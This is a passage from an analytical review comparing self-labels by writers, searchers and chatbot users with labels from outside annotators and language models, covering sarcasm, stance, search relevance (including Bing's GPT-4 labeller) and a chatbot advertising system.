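In a separate test, Yeo and Jaidka compared how well models could predict each kind of label from the text. For pleasantness, the best F1 was 0.74 with writers' labels and 0.58 with outsiders'. This is surprising, because the outsiders had only the text to go on, which should make their labels easier to predict. Their ratings may have been noisy, since each was the average of only two people's answers. How expected the event had been was an exception, with an F1 of 0.49 for writers' labels and 0.57 for outsiders'. The higher score doesn't show that the outsiders were right, because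 they may have relied on cues in the text that a model can also learn, even if the cues have little to do with what the writer had expected.

### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Sarcasm is a useful test because, in one common sense of the word, whether a remark is sarcastic depends on what its author intended. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones that they had already posted. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it sincerely. In one example, a user thanked an author for being so entertaining at a book signing. The user explained that the author had accused them of lying about having a flight to catch.

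The final dataset has 4,484 tweets, of which 777 are sarcastic. Three annotators labelled each tweet in a test set, and Oprea and Magdy took the majority answer:

| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The annotators missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not meant that way. Their F1 was 0.616.

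These counts give a kappa of about 0.51 between the authors and the majority vote. Pairs of annotators agreed less, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39, so many of their mistakes must have been independent, and voting removed some of them. By contrast, the customer service annotators agreed with one another much more than with the customers. More annotators would probably have improved the labels for the tweets but made little difference for the customer messages.

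Oprea and Magdy also tested sarcasm detectors that had done well on older datasets. Their highest earlier F1 score was 0.874, on tweets that were labeled sarcastic if they had a hashtag such as #sarcasm. On iSarcasm, no detector scored above 0.364.

Readers can easily read too much into this result, partly because Oprea and Magdy don't explicitly say which tweets they used to train the detectors. If they used the older datasets, the drop suggests that what a detector learns from hashtags and annotators' labels doesn't transfer well to sarcasm as authors define it. If they used iSarcasm's own training tweets, the detectors did badly despite learning from authors' own labels, perhaps because about 3,600 tweets were too few. The dataset includes a training portion, which hints that they used iSarcasm's tweets.

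Another complication is that only 19% of the test tweets were sarcastic, and such class imbalance tends to lower F1. A rule that labels everything sarcastic would score about 0.67 on a balanced test set but 0.32 on this one. One detector scored 0.666 on an older, balanced dataset and 0.318 on iSarcasm, but a drop of that size doesn't have to mean that the tweets were harder. The best detector's 0.364 is barely above the rule's score on this test set, while the human annotators' 0.616 is clearly above it.

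But imbalance probably isn't the whole explanation. Human annotators labeled about 20% of the tweets in another older dataset as sarcastic, and a detector that scored 0.741 there scored 0.342 on iSarcasm. That comparison holds only if both scores are for the sarcastic class alone. Oprea and Magdy don't specify whether the scores on the older datasets are for that class or an average over both classes, which would be higher.

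An outsider also checked the self-labels in iSarcasm. This linguist read each sarcastic tweet with its author's explanation and removed the tweet if the explanation was unclear or unjustified. Users submitted 1,236 sarcastic tweets, and only 777 passed all the checks. All but one of the 3,708 non-sarcastic tweets passed, so the linguist probably removed most of the rejected sarcastic tweets.

Removing careless answers makes the comparison fairer, but removing real sarcasm that its author couldn't explain well would make the annotators look better than they are, because those tweets were probably hard to recognise. The non-sarcastic tweets had no comparable check, so some of the 50 that annotators called sarcastic may have been mislabelled by an author in a hurry to find three examples.

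### A larger sarcasm dataset and the author's past tweets

Plepi, Buski and Flek (2023), in *Personalized Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Detection on Twitter*, collected about 35,000 tweets without asking anyone to label them. They searched for replies containing "being sarcastic". When someone wrote "I was being sarcastic" about their own earlier tweet, the researchers recorded that tweet as intended sarcasm. When somebody else wrote "he's being sarcastic", they recorded it as perceived sarcasm. In a hand-checked sample, about 5% of the replies that passed their filter weren't pointing out sarcasm.

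This method finds self-labels only for tweets that outsiders misread. Each of the 12,574 examples of intended sarcasm came with a reply from someone who had missed it, which is usually why the author had to explain. Some authors may have had a motive to mislabel their tweets, since someone might also write "I was being sarcastic" after a sincere remark goes down badly.

A model that read only the tweet detected sarcasm with an F1 of 0.744. Adding a summary of the author's earlier tweets, which had no sarcasm labels, raised this to 0.793. The gain supports the argument that an outsider needs information about the writer, although the model may also have learned which topics sarcastic people post about. Differences in topic could help the model because the non-sarcastic tweets were a random selection, while the sarcastic ones came from arguments in which someone needed to explain a joke.

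The 0.744 can't be compared directly with the 0.364 on iSarcasm, because about half of the tweets in the 0.744 test were sarcastic. Labelling every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.64 there.

### Opinions in tweets and in surveys

Oprea and Magdy asked authors about a particular tweet. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, instead studied whether a tweet reveals what its author would tell a pollster. They used a repeated American survey that covered Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and Covid vaccines, and in which 14% of respondents had given their Twitter handles. Five of the researchers labelled 1,372 tweets by 1,129 respondents as for, against or neutral, without knowing the authors' survey answers.

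Among people who gave a definite answer in the survey, the annotators' pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine and anti-lockdown labels matched their answers more than 90% of the time. The opposite labels were less reliable. About 30% of the people the annotators judged to be in favour of masks or vaccines had given an anti-mask or anti-vaccine answer, and about 25% of those they judged to be against Trump said they had voted for him or would do so.

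Those error rates would be lower for ordinary users. Joseph and colleagues tried to sample equal numbers of supporters and opponents, but 66% of respondents supported masks and 15% opposed them. If the sample had equal numbers of each, a 30% error rate in the sample would correspond to about 9% among all respondents.

The annotators almost never identified people whose survey answers were neutral, partly because the researchers counted someone who was "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated as neutral. An annotator who judged that person to be in favour was arguably right. Other neutral answers may have been non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no settled opinion on the question, and people seldom tweet about such questions. Most of the mask surveys took place in May and June 2020, but most of the tweets about masks came from July onwards, when the issue had become partisan.

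Changes of mind explain only part of the gap. Many of the vaccine tweets announced that the author had just been vaccinated, and some of those authors had earlier said in the survey that they wouldn't be. But Joseph and colleagues found that two survey answers matched substantially more often than a tweet and a survey answer the same time apart, whatever the interval. If changes of mind explained the whole gap, the two rates would be about the same.

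The remaining possible sources of mismatch between the authors' and annotators' labels are the reader and the tweet. Misreading clearly contributes to the mismatch on lockdowns. Parents complained about homeschooling while supporting the policy that had closed the schools, and the annotators often couldn't agree on what such tweets meant. Neither annotator was very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets, and their agreement on those tweets was low, with an alpha of only 0.40.

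For masks, vaccines and Trump, what people choose to post is a more likely cause of the mismatch between annotators' labels and survey answers. A Trump voter who posts only his criticisms of Trump, for example, will look like an opponent even to a careful reader. When both annotators were very confident, they agreed on nearly every tweet. Where their labels differed from the survey, the tweets consistently looked more liberal. Twitter's users leaned left at the time, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that this affected which opinions people were willing to express.

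The study can't measure how much each cause contributes. That would require a third label, in which authors say what position they meant each tweet to express. If the author and the annotator gave a tweet the same label but the author's survey answer differed, the mismatch would not be due to the annotator misreading the tweet.

### How well authors agree with themselves

All these comparisons use the author's answer as the standard, but that answer sometimes seems to be wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, 9.2% of the authors' labels seemed to have no reasonable connection to the post, but the researchers kept them.

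If authors labeled the same posts twice, some weeks apart, their agreement with themselves would give a benchmark for the outsiders' scores. If the two sets of labels matched with an F1 of only 0.60, for example, the matched annotators' 0.32 would look much better than it does against a perfect score of 1. Li and colleagues, and Oprea and Magdy, collected each author's labels only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between authors and outsiders in their studies comes from authors who would have answered differently on another day.

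The repeated surveys in Joseph and colleagues' study come closest to such a check. People's stated opinions were fairly consistent across the surveys, so much of the mismatch with their tweets isn't random survey noise, although people can give the same false answer each time.

### What improves outside labels

Outsiders agree with authors most when the wording is explicit. In the posts where outsiders matched authors almost perfectly, Li and colleagues found that authors had named the emotion or used a stock phrase for it, such as "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. However, the customer service study shows that people can use such phrases without feeling the emotion.

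Annotators can often tell when the wording isn't explicit enough. When at least one of Joseph and colleagues' annotators was very confident, their alpha was about 0.7 or higher on every topic. A project with a limited budget could collect outside labels first and ask authors only about the texts on which annotators were unsure, though this would miss texts that all the annotators label confidently but wrongly.

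Sharing the author's background helps annotators a little. In Li and colleagues' study, individual annotators who matched the author's age group, gender and race had an average F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for those who didn't. The difference looks larger after a majority vote. On at least half of the posts compared, the unmatched annotators' majority vote contained none of the emotions the author had marked, while the median F1 for the matched annotators was 0.29. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

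Telling annotators to take the writer's point of view may also help, but it doesn't eliminate errors. Annotators still made errors when Li and colleagues told them to identify the emotions that the author expressed, and when Joseph and colleagues had them judge what the user believed.

Each outside label is cheaper than the writer's own, but the saving can disappear when a project needs several outside labels per text. *CAREBench* paid £4.20 for each first-person annotation and £1.68 for each third-person one, so five outsiders cost £8.40 per story, twice as much as its writer.

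## Search engines: judgments by the person who typed the query

People who use a search engine usually know what they want, but the few words they type often don't make it clear. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) used real Bing queries as test cases, including "what target stors's policies for shoplifting". The person who typed it could have been a shop worker, a law student or the parent of a teenager who had just been caught, and each would want different pages.

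Search companies usually ask people other than the searcher to judge the results. These assessors give each page a relevance label, which records how useful it is for a query. Engineers use the labels to train the software that ranks the results and to check whether a change has improved it.

Search researchers can also avoid part of the criterion problem, because they don't have to treat the searcher's own label as correct. They can build one good list of results and one deliberately worse list, then test whether the searcher or a stranger is better at telling them apart.

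### Query owners and strangers

Chouldechova and Mease (2013) ran this test with Google's results in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*. Seven times over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of paid American assessors to look through their Google history and contribute one query they had typed for personal reasons. They collected 23,530 queries, each with a known owner.

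In each of six experiments, assessors saw a query with two lists of ten results side by side. They chose the list they would prefer if they had typed the query, or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors picked at random from the same pool. The screen didn't show whether a query was the assessor's own, so assessors could recognise their queries only from memory. The same people judged both their own queries and other people's, so a difference in general skill between two groups can't explain the results.

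To build the lists, Chouldechova and Mease assumed that Google's own order is better, on average, than any rearrangement of it. The last two columns below give the smallest number of assessors needed to show a statistically significant preference for the better list.

| | Better list | Worse list | Owners needed | Non-owners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The 1st, then the 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 |
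| 2 | Google's top ten | Two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The 11th and 12th results moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The same, with the 21st result inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| 5 | Google's top ten | The top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

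An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse one. Owners had the higher average in all five experiments, by 0.003 to 0.049 points. The difference was statistically significant in experiments 1, 2 and 5, but not in 3 and 4. Even the largest gap is small, equivalent to about five in every hundred owners switching from "no preference" to the better list. Strangers also preferred the better list on average in every experiment, so their judgments were still useful.

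Even a small gap between owners' and strangers' average scores can greatly reduce the number of assessors needed, because that number is proportional to one divided by the square of the average score. If strangers average 0.10 and owners 0.14, detecting the difference takes 49% fewer owners than strangers. If strangers average 0.33 and owners 0.37, it takes only 20% fewer. Owners' judgments should therefore help most with subtle changes, provided the gap stays the same size. The gap isn't always that stable. The change in experiment 4 was very subtle, but using owners reduced the number needed by only 11%.

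The owners' advantage over strangers differed between experiments. In experiment 1, owners chose the worse list about as often as strangers did but said "no preference" less often. In experiment 5, owners chose the worse list less often than strangers did. In one query from experiment 5, "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", the word "Mastercard" was removed. A stranger may not know whether a missing word matters, but the owner probably remembers why they typed it.

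Owners might also have preferred lists they had seen before. In experiments 2, 3 and 5, the better list was Google's actual top ten, which the owner may have looked at when first searching. Chouldechova and Mease designed experiment 1 to avoid this by replacing everything below the first result in both lists. Owners still did better there, by about 0.04 points, so familiarity can't explain the whole difference.

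The scoring may understate what owners know. Google's order is better on average, but for some queries the rearranged list must have suited the owner more, and an owner who correctly chose it would still score −1.

Experiment 6 tested a real change to Google's search algorithm. Hired assessors had disliked the change, while measurements from live users were much closer to neutral. In the experiment, strangers again disliked it and owners were roughly neutral, so the owners' answers were closer to the live data. This is the most practical result in the study and also the hardest to check, because Chouldechova and Mease couldn't reveal what the change was or publish the live data.

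The method is hard to use routinely. A company can't trace a query in its logs to the person who typed it and ask for labels, and owners who volunteer eventually drop out. The queries they contribute are also unusual, with spelling mistakes about half as common in this sample as in Google's American logs. Chouldechova and Mease also encouraged assessors to leave out highly personal queries, which strangers may understand least.

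### Judges at different distances from the topic

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge. "Gold" judges had written the search topic and were experts in the task, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't written the topic, and "bronze" judges were not experts and hadn't written the topic. The study looked at search inside an organisation, using a collection based on the work of science communicators at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency.

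The three groups agreed little about individual documents. Changing the judges also changed the search systems' scores and rankings, by small but consistent amounts. Two published versions of the abstract reach different conclusions about whether bronze judges can replace the others. Microsoft's copy says they "may not be able to substitute". The copy held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008) as authors, says they may be able to, with some caution. Both versions say gold judges are preferable.

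Rankings of search engines can stay much the same despite a lot of disagreement over labels, because random mistakes, such as a stranger mislabeling one page in ten, affect all the systems about equally. Systematic misunderstandings do more harm. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give the example of people who type a query to reach a particular website. Suppose someone types the name of their bank because they want to log in, and assessors think a news article about the bank is just as good. A search engine that puts the bank's own site first will then get too little credit.

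People who write a search topic also make mistakes when judging pages for it. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) wrote the topics for a web search test. One of them and two outsiders then judged the relevance of the page in each of 10,333 pairs of topic and page. The outsiders accepted more pages. When the researchers rechecked pages that they had rejected and outsiders had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant.

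This recheck suggests that outsiders are sometimes right when they disagree with the owner. It doesn't give the owners' overall error rate, because it covered only disputed pages, and knowing that an outsider had accepted a page may have made the researchers more generous. They had also judged more than 200 pages for each topic, so tiredness may explain some of the original errors. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the outsiders' motivation and training may matter more than whether the judge wrote the topic.

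Outsiders also judge relevance well when the searcher explains what they want. For *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues, 2016), 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, described searches they needed to do. Their descriptions averaged 86 words and covered what they were looking for, why they wanted it and what would count as relevant. For each of 16 of these searches, the searcher and five outsiders judged the same 15 pages.

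The outsiders' judgments matched the owner's 79% of the time overall, 84% for searches with a single answer (such as the year the original Vienna State Opera House was completed) and 75% for open-ended ones. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.545 for all six people and 0.526 for the five outsiders alone. The outsiders therefore agreed with the owner at least as well as they agreed with one another, unlike the annotators in the Dutch customer service study.

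The two search studies are compatible, because Chouldechova and Mease's strangers saw only the query. An outsider who reads a written explanation learns some of what the owner knows, but not all of it. A majority vote of Wakeling and colleagues' five outsiders matched the owner 79% of the time, the same as a single outsider. If the outsiders' errors had been independent, the majority would have matched about 93% of the time. The remaining disagreements may come from things the owner didn't write down, or from owners who departed from their own descriptions. One participant was unsure whether to judge pages by what they had wanted or by what they had written.

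### Using searchers' feedback to choose a model labeller

Microsoft found a way to use searchers' own judgments without asking searchers to label everything. Thomas and colleagues describe how Bing does it:

1. Employees, contractors and members of the public mark results as good, neutral or bad for searches that they are doing for their own purposes. They do this during the search or soon afterwards, and the record includes a description of what they wanted.
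2. Engineers turn these marks into pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. At the time of the study they had about 2.5 million pairs, in about ten languages.
3. They try different language models and prompts, and keep the combination that agrees best with the searchers.
4. That model labels results on a much larger scale.
5. Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work, and a specialist team investigates any change in how often they disagree.

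The searchers' preferences also gave Microsoft a standard for comparing the model with its human labellers:

| | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Cost relative to typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | +28% | One-twentieth |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |

These figures show who agreed with searchers most, but not how often anyone was right.

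Like human annotators who didn't type the query, GPT-4 is limited to what the query and description reveal. It can still predict the searcher's judgments more accurately than they do, because they often judge less accurately than the text allows, for example when they rush or misunderstand what searchers usually want.

Engineers need the searchers' feedback only to choose the best prompt. This takes far fewer labels than teaching the model about web pages, which it has already learned about from an enormous amount of text. Thomas and colleagues checked this on TREC-Robust, a public test collection in which the people who wrote the topics also labelled the documents. The researchers wrote 42 paraphrases of a prompt, chose the best one using 1,500 labelled documents and tested it on another 1,500. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the documents, and in 989 of them the chosen prompt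 beat the original on the test documents.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference, with agreement with the topic authors ranging from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.72 across the 42 paraphrases. The original prompt scored 0.64 and described the top grade as "highly relevant, very helpful for this query". The version that scored 0.72 called it a "great match" and simplified the rest of the instructions. It isn't obvious from reading the two versions which would do better. In an earlier study, two groups of trained human assessors had a kappa of 0.52. A team that picked a prompt without checking it against owners' labels might get a labeller slightly worse than a second trained assessor or a much better one, and wouldn't know which.

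Larger changes to the prompt had even less predictable effects. Asking the model to rate a page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04, and asking it to imagine five separate judges lowered it by 0.13.

When Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranking software on the model's labels, Bing gained about six months' worth of normal improvement in one step. This is evidence that labels closer to searchers' judgments can train a better search engine, though the only source is Microsoft's account of its own product. The improvement is also relative to training on Microsoft's previous labels, so it doesn't show how much Bing would have improved if Microsoft had collected enough of the searchers' own labels to train on directly.

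The results may overstate how accurate the model would be on ordinary queries, because the searchers whose preferences served as the standard had described what they wanted. Thomas and colleagues expect the labels to be less accurate for queries without a description.

### Replications and objections

Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA, an open version of Bing's method, using GPT-4o. They applied it to 77 sets of results that 19 teams had submitted to TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by NIST. UMBRELA's labels put the systems in much the same order as the labels from NIST's assessors. Letting assessors edit the model's labels, or using the model to discard irrelevant passages first, didn't bring the rankings noticeably closer to those from fully manual labels.

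This replication supports using a model in place of NIST's assessors, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict searchers' preferences, because the queries came from Bing's logs and the assessors had not typed them. Only Microsoft's test used searchers' preferences as the standard, and it relied on private data and an in-house version of GPT-4.

Even the rankings of search systems differ somewhat between GPT-4's labels and human labels. On TREC-Robust, rankings of 110 systems based on GPT-4's labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.77 to 0.86 with the rankings based on human labels. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 89% to 93% of pairs were in the same order. An earlier study found a tau of 0.94 between rankings based on different human assessors' labels, or 97% of pairs in the same order. GPT-4 was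 much less reliable at identifying which queries the systems handled badly, with a tau of only 0.42 to 0.44.

The measure researchers use to score search systems can also affect whether models' labels rank those systems as human labels do. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews work in which the two kinds of labels produced similar rankings on measures that give extra credit for putting relevant pages near the top. In one study it cites, the rankings did not match when the measure was the share of relevant pages in the first ten results.

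Models can rate results too highly. On queries labelled entirely by hand, NIST's assessors judged an average of 172 passages per query completely irrelevant, while UMBRELA gave only 108 that label. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) warns that inflated labels can hide real differences between search systems, since a system gets credit for weak results as well as good ones. But on TREC-Robust, GPT-4 with Bing's best prompt design was stricter than the topic authors, labelling 44% of the documents irrelevant compared with their 33%.

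Website owners could exploit some of the models' mistakes. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model labelled an irrelevant document "perfectly relevant", and *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) describes how adding a query's words to a document can cause such errors. Chouldechova and Mease cite a study in which human assessors without specialist knowledge also paid too much attention to whether a page contained the query's keywords.

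Search engines increasingly use language models to rank results too. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a model labeller may favour systems built on similar models, and that engineers who optimise for its labels may fit their systems to its quirks. They saw no sign of either problem at Bing, where the model's labels were still closer to searchers' judgments than the human labellers' were. Detecting these problems elsewhere would also require new judgments from searchers, because a second model might share the first one's quirks.

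One alternative is to train a separate small classifier for each topic. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) did this with 64 to 256 human judgments per topic and used the classifiers to label the remaining documents. When there were many unlabelled documents, the prompted models seemed to mark more irrelevant ones as relevant, and their labels reproduced the human ranking of systems less well. A few dozen judgments can show what an assessor counts as relevant to a particular topic, which a general prompt can't. The same approach could work with the person who typed the query, but only for searches important enough that they would label 64 pages.

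## A field experiment in which chatbot users labelled their own messages

Few searchers would label 64 pages, but a chatbot user may well answer a short question about a message they have just sent. Ma and colleagues built a system that asks such questions during chats. They ran it on echo, a free commercial chatbot that shows users product recommendations, and collected 185,548 answers in October and November 2025. Their method, which they call author labelling, resembles ecological momentary assessment in psychology, in which researchers ask people how they feel during daily life instead of relying on their memory later.

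### Three arguments for asking the author

Ma and colleagues first argue that even a skilled outsider can't resolve ambiguity about what a writer meant. They cite the annotators in Oprea and Magdy's sarcasm study as an example. They also cite a 2017 study by Buechel and Hahn, in which annotators produced better labels when told to consider the writer's viewpoint. That result slightly weakens the argument, because it suggests that some of the outsiders' errors come from how they approach the task rather than from missing information.

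Ma and colleagues' second argument is that the ambiguity annotators find in a text comes mostly from using outsiders, since the meaning should be clearer to the author. They are replying to researchers who treat disagreement between annotators as useful evidence that a text is ambiguous. Their argument is convincing when the author had one definite meaning in mind. But someone who types "How to make a blanket?" may have several motives or no particular motive, and then the annotators' disagreement reflects something true about the author.

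The third argument concerns abstention. An annotator who answers "not sure" usually lacks information about the author, while an author who answers "none of the above" more likely means that no label on the list fits. An engineer can look for more context in the first case, but the second is a reason to change the list or make the model less confident. The customer service data in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* are consistent with this argument, since customers occasionally chose "label not found" for their own messages and the outside annotators never did.

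That evidence is thin, because an author may also abstain to dismiss a question. The experiments on echo add little to it. The sample questions that Ma and colleagues print each offer four answers, none of which means "none of these". An author whose feeling wasn't listed had to pick something else, which added noise to the self-labels.

### How the system decides what to ask

A filter first removes spam and greetings. A small language model then checks which features from a list are relevant to each remaining message. A feature is a fact about the user that could help in choosing a product, such as their mood or how soon they want to buy. Mood is relevant to almost every message, while urgency matters only if the user seems to be shopping. If enough features are relevant, a pop-up asks the user four questions, each answered with one click or one word. The system enforces a minimum reading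 time of five seconds.

During the two months, 22,077 users sent 928,078 messages. About 6% of the messages led to a pop-up, and users answered 84% of the questions they saw.

ECHO, the learning system behind the pop-up, uses a separate model to guess each feature. A selector then scores every guess separately for relevance and uncertainty. The most relevant guesses go to a recommender, which looks for a matching product and decides whether to advertise it.

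Suppose a user writes that she wants a new health insurer that covers dental care. One feature model predicts that she wants to switch this month. The selector rates this prediction as relevant but uncertain, so the system generates a question about when she wants to switch and includes "this month" among the answers.

Her response trains the system through a loss, a number for how wrong a prediction was, which training tries to reduce. Ma and colleagues use two losses and keep them apart:

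- Her answer to the question corrects the model that guessed her timing. It also corrects the selector's uncertainty score, with a loss of 0 if she chose the model's guess and 1 if she chose something else. For a typed answer, the loss depends on how far its meaning is from the guess.
- Her reaction to the advertisement, such as a click, corrects the selector's relevance scores. It never reaches the feature models.

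The separation is useful because an advertisement can fail for more than one reason. If she ignores it, the guess about her timing may have been wrong, or her timing may not have mattered. A model trained on clicks alone might also learn to output "this month" whenever that leads to more clicks, even when it is false. Training the feature model only on users' answers teaches it to predict what people say about themselves.

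However, offering the model's own guess as an answer risks making the system more confident even though it has learned nothing about the user. A user who clicks at random on one of four answers has a 25% chance of confirming the guess, and a hurried user may be more likely than that to accept a plausible suggestion.

Ma and colleagues also tried training separate feature models for individual users, but had limited success and trained on all users' self-labels instead. The models applied to any one user were therefore trained mostly on other people's self-labels.

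### The advertising trial

Ma and colleagues trained the feature models for about two weeks on roughly 50,000 answers, then switched on the recommender for four weeks. For eight days of those four weeks, the chatbot also showed advertisements from an established advertising company.

| | ECHO | Advertising company |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of product | Features of the user, matched to echo's catalogue | Keywords in the message |
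| Form | Text that a language model wrote to fit the conversation | Banner |
| Advertisements shown | 10,378 | 1,711 |
| Clicks | 789 | 24 |
| Clicks per 100 advertisements | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Ma and colleagues report a click-through rate of 7.52% for ECHO, although 789 clicks on 10,378 advertisements is 7.60%. They describe the result as a 537% improvement, but 537% is the ratio of the two rates (about 5.4 to 1), so the improvement is closer to 440%. The click count includes repeated clicks on the same advertisement, so fewer than 7.6% of the advertisements may have received a click.

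The difference is too large to be luck. If the clicks were independent, 24 clicks on 1,711 banners would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.1%, less than a third of ECHO's. ECHO's longer period doesn't explain the difference either. Click rates were highest soon after each kind of advertisement appeared, and then fell. The banners' average comes entirely from their first eight days, so novelty should have helped the banners more than ECHO.

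But the trial can't show that self-labels caused the difference, because the two systems also used different advertisements. A recommendation written as a helpful part of the conversation may attract more clicks than a banner, even if the system has never asked users a question. Each system also chose when to advertise, so the two were compared on different messages. And ECHO's click rate levelled off after its early peak instead of rising as more answers came in, although fading novelty could have hidden some learning.

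To isolate the effect of who labels the training data, researchers would need four copies of ECHO that differ only in the source of their new labels. Users and attentive outsiders would answer the same questions about the same messages. Researchers would train one copy on the users' answers, another on the outsiders' and a third on a language model's, and would give the fourth no new labels. All four would use the same catalogue, writing style and rule for when to advertise, and researchers would randomly assign each user to a copy.

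Every user should also see the same questions, since asking someone about a purchase may itself make them more interested in buying. The recommender should choose each user's advertisement without access to that user's own answers, except in a separate group. Otherwise the test would not separate the value of self-labels as training data from the value of asking the customer.

Such a trial would have to be large. Researchers would need about 10,400 advertisements in each group, as many as ECHO displayed in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the click rate from 7.6% to 6.6%. This assumes that clicks are independent, and the trial would need more advertisements if a few users did much of the clicking.

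### How often outsiders chose the author's answer

In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues gave outsiders some of the questions that users had already answered about their own feelings. They took six questions from each of 327 users who had answered at least ten, for a total of 1,962 questions. A language model had written each question and its four answer options to suit the conversation, so an option might be "concerned about pollution" instead of just "concerned".

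The researchers collected outside labels from three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B), 196 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks), and 30 volunteers described as experts. They found the volunteers through personal contacts, briefed them individually and had them label 300 of the questions. Each of the three sources gave three labels to every question it covered.

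| | Match with the author | Kappa within the group | Match when all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 42.76% | 0.36 | 50.5% |
| Experts | 42.33% | 0.12 | 63.0% |
| Crowd workers | 33.18% | 0.07 | 37.4% |

Guessing at random would match the author 25% of the time. The paper's text swaps the first two percentages and lists 42.76% for the experts. Its table is probably right, because the experts' 42.33% is 127 of 300 questions, and no whole number out of 300 comes to 42.76%. The mistake hardly matters, since the experts' margin of error is more than five points either way.

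The crowd workers' score is a poor measure of what an outsider can know. They averaged 18 seconds per question, but the conversations averaged 125 to 140 words, which take at least 30 seconds to read even at a fast 250 words a minute. Ma and colleagues conclude that the workers probably didn't read every conversation in full, and suspect that some also gave false demographic details.

The experts took 34 seconds, yet all three chose the same answer on only 46 of the 300 questions. On those 46 they matched the author 29 times (63%), though with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 76%. The models were unanimous on 38% of their questions and matched the author on only half of those, so agreement between models was a weaker sign that they were right than agreement between experts.

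*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also reports low agreement between outside annotators. Two people judged whether users in real chatbot logs had completed their tasks, and their kappa was 0.25.

Some of the disagreement between outside annotators and users comes from the questions. One user asked for indoor pools heated to 96 degrees around Panama City, Florida, and the system asked what was driving the need for one. The possible answers were looking to relax, needing stress relief, just being curious and seeking comfort. An annotator who chose "looking to relax" when the user had clicked "need stress relief" scored zero, despite having understood the user well. In other questions, the system assumed the user was feeling an emotion. When a user wrote "no, i want the tiktok styles", it asked which emotion was driving their "school meal rant".

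Careless self-labels would lower every outsider's score too. If 30% of users' answers were random clicks, someone who always knew what the user felt would match 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 77.5% of the labels. Nobody asked users the same question twice, so the actual share of random clicks is unknown. The 42% is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't reliably match users' labels on these questions, but it doesn't show that they misread users' feelings 58% of the time.

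### Predicting a user's next answer

Ma and colleagues recognise that matching the user's own labels means little if those labels are noise, and their prediction test addresses this problem. A language model predicted a user's answer to one question after seeing the other five questions the user had answered, with answers from the user, the experts, the crowd workers or the models. The five questions stayed the same whichever source supplied the answers, so the test comes much closer than the advertising trial to varying only the label source.

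The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three runs:

| Source of the five answers | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 43.1 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| Experts | 41.6 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Language models | 39.7 | 41.5 | 42.7 |
| Crowd workers | 37.5 | 40.2 | 40.8 |

The user's own answers led to the best predictions with all three models. They beat the language models' labels by 3.4 to 4.7 points, and the scores for both sources varied by less than a point between runs. Their lead of 1.5 to 5.8 points over the experts' labels is less certain. The scores for the experts' labels had a standard deviation between runs of about 2.5 to 3.3 points, probably because the experts had labelled far fewer questions.

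One would expect this if a user's answers contain information that the text doesn't. A language model's labels for five earlier messages are guesses from those messages, so they add little information that a second model couldn't infer from the same text. Llama 3.3 70B did no better with five model labels than the three models had done as annotators with no earlier answers.

Answering habits, such as always picking the mildest option, still give self-labels an advantage in this test, because the predicting model was given the wording of the user's earlier answers and could detect a preference for mild wording. It wasn't given the options the user had turned down, so it couldn't detect a habit of always clicking the first option, and that habit can't explain the advantage.

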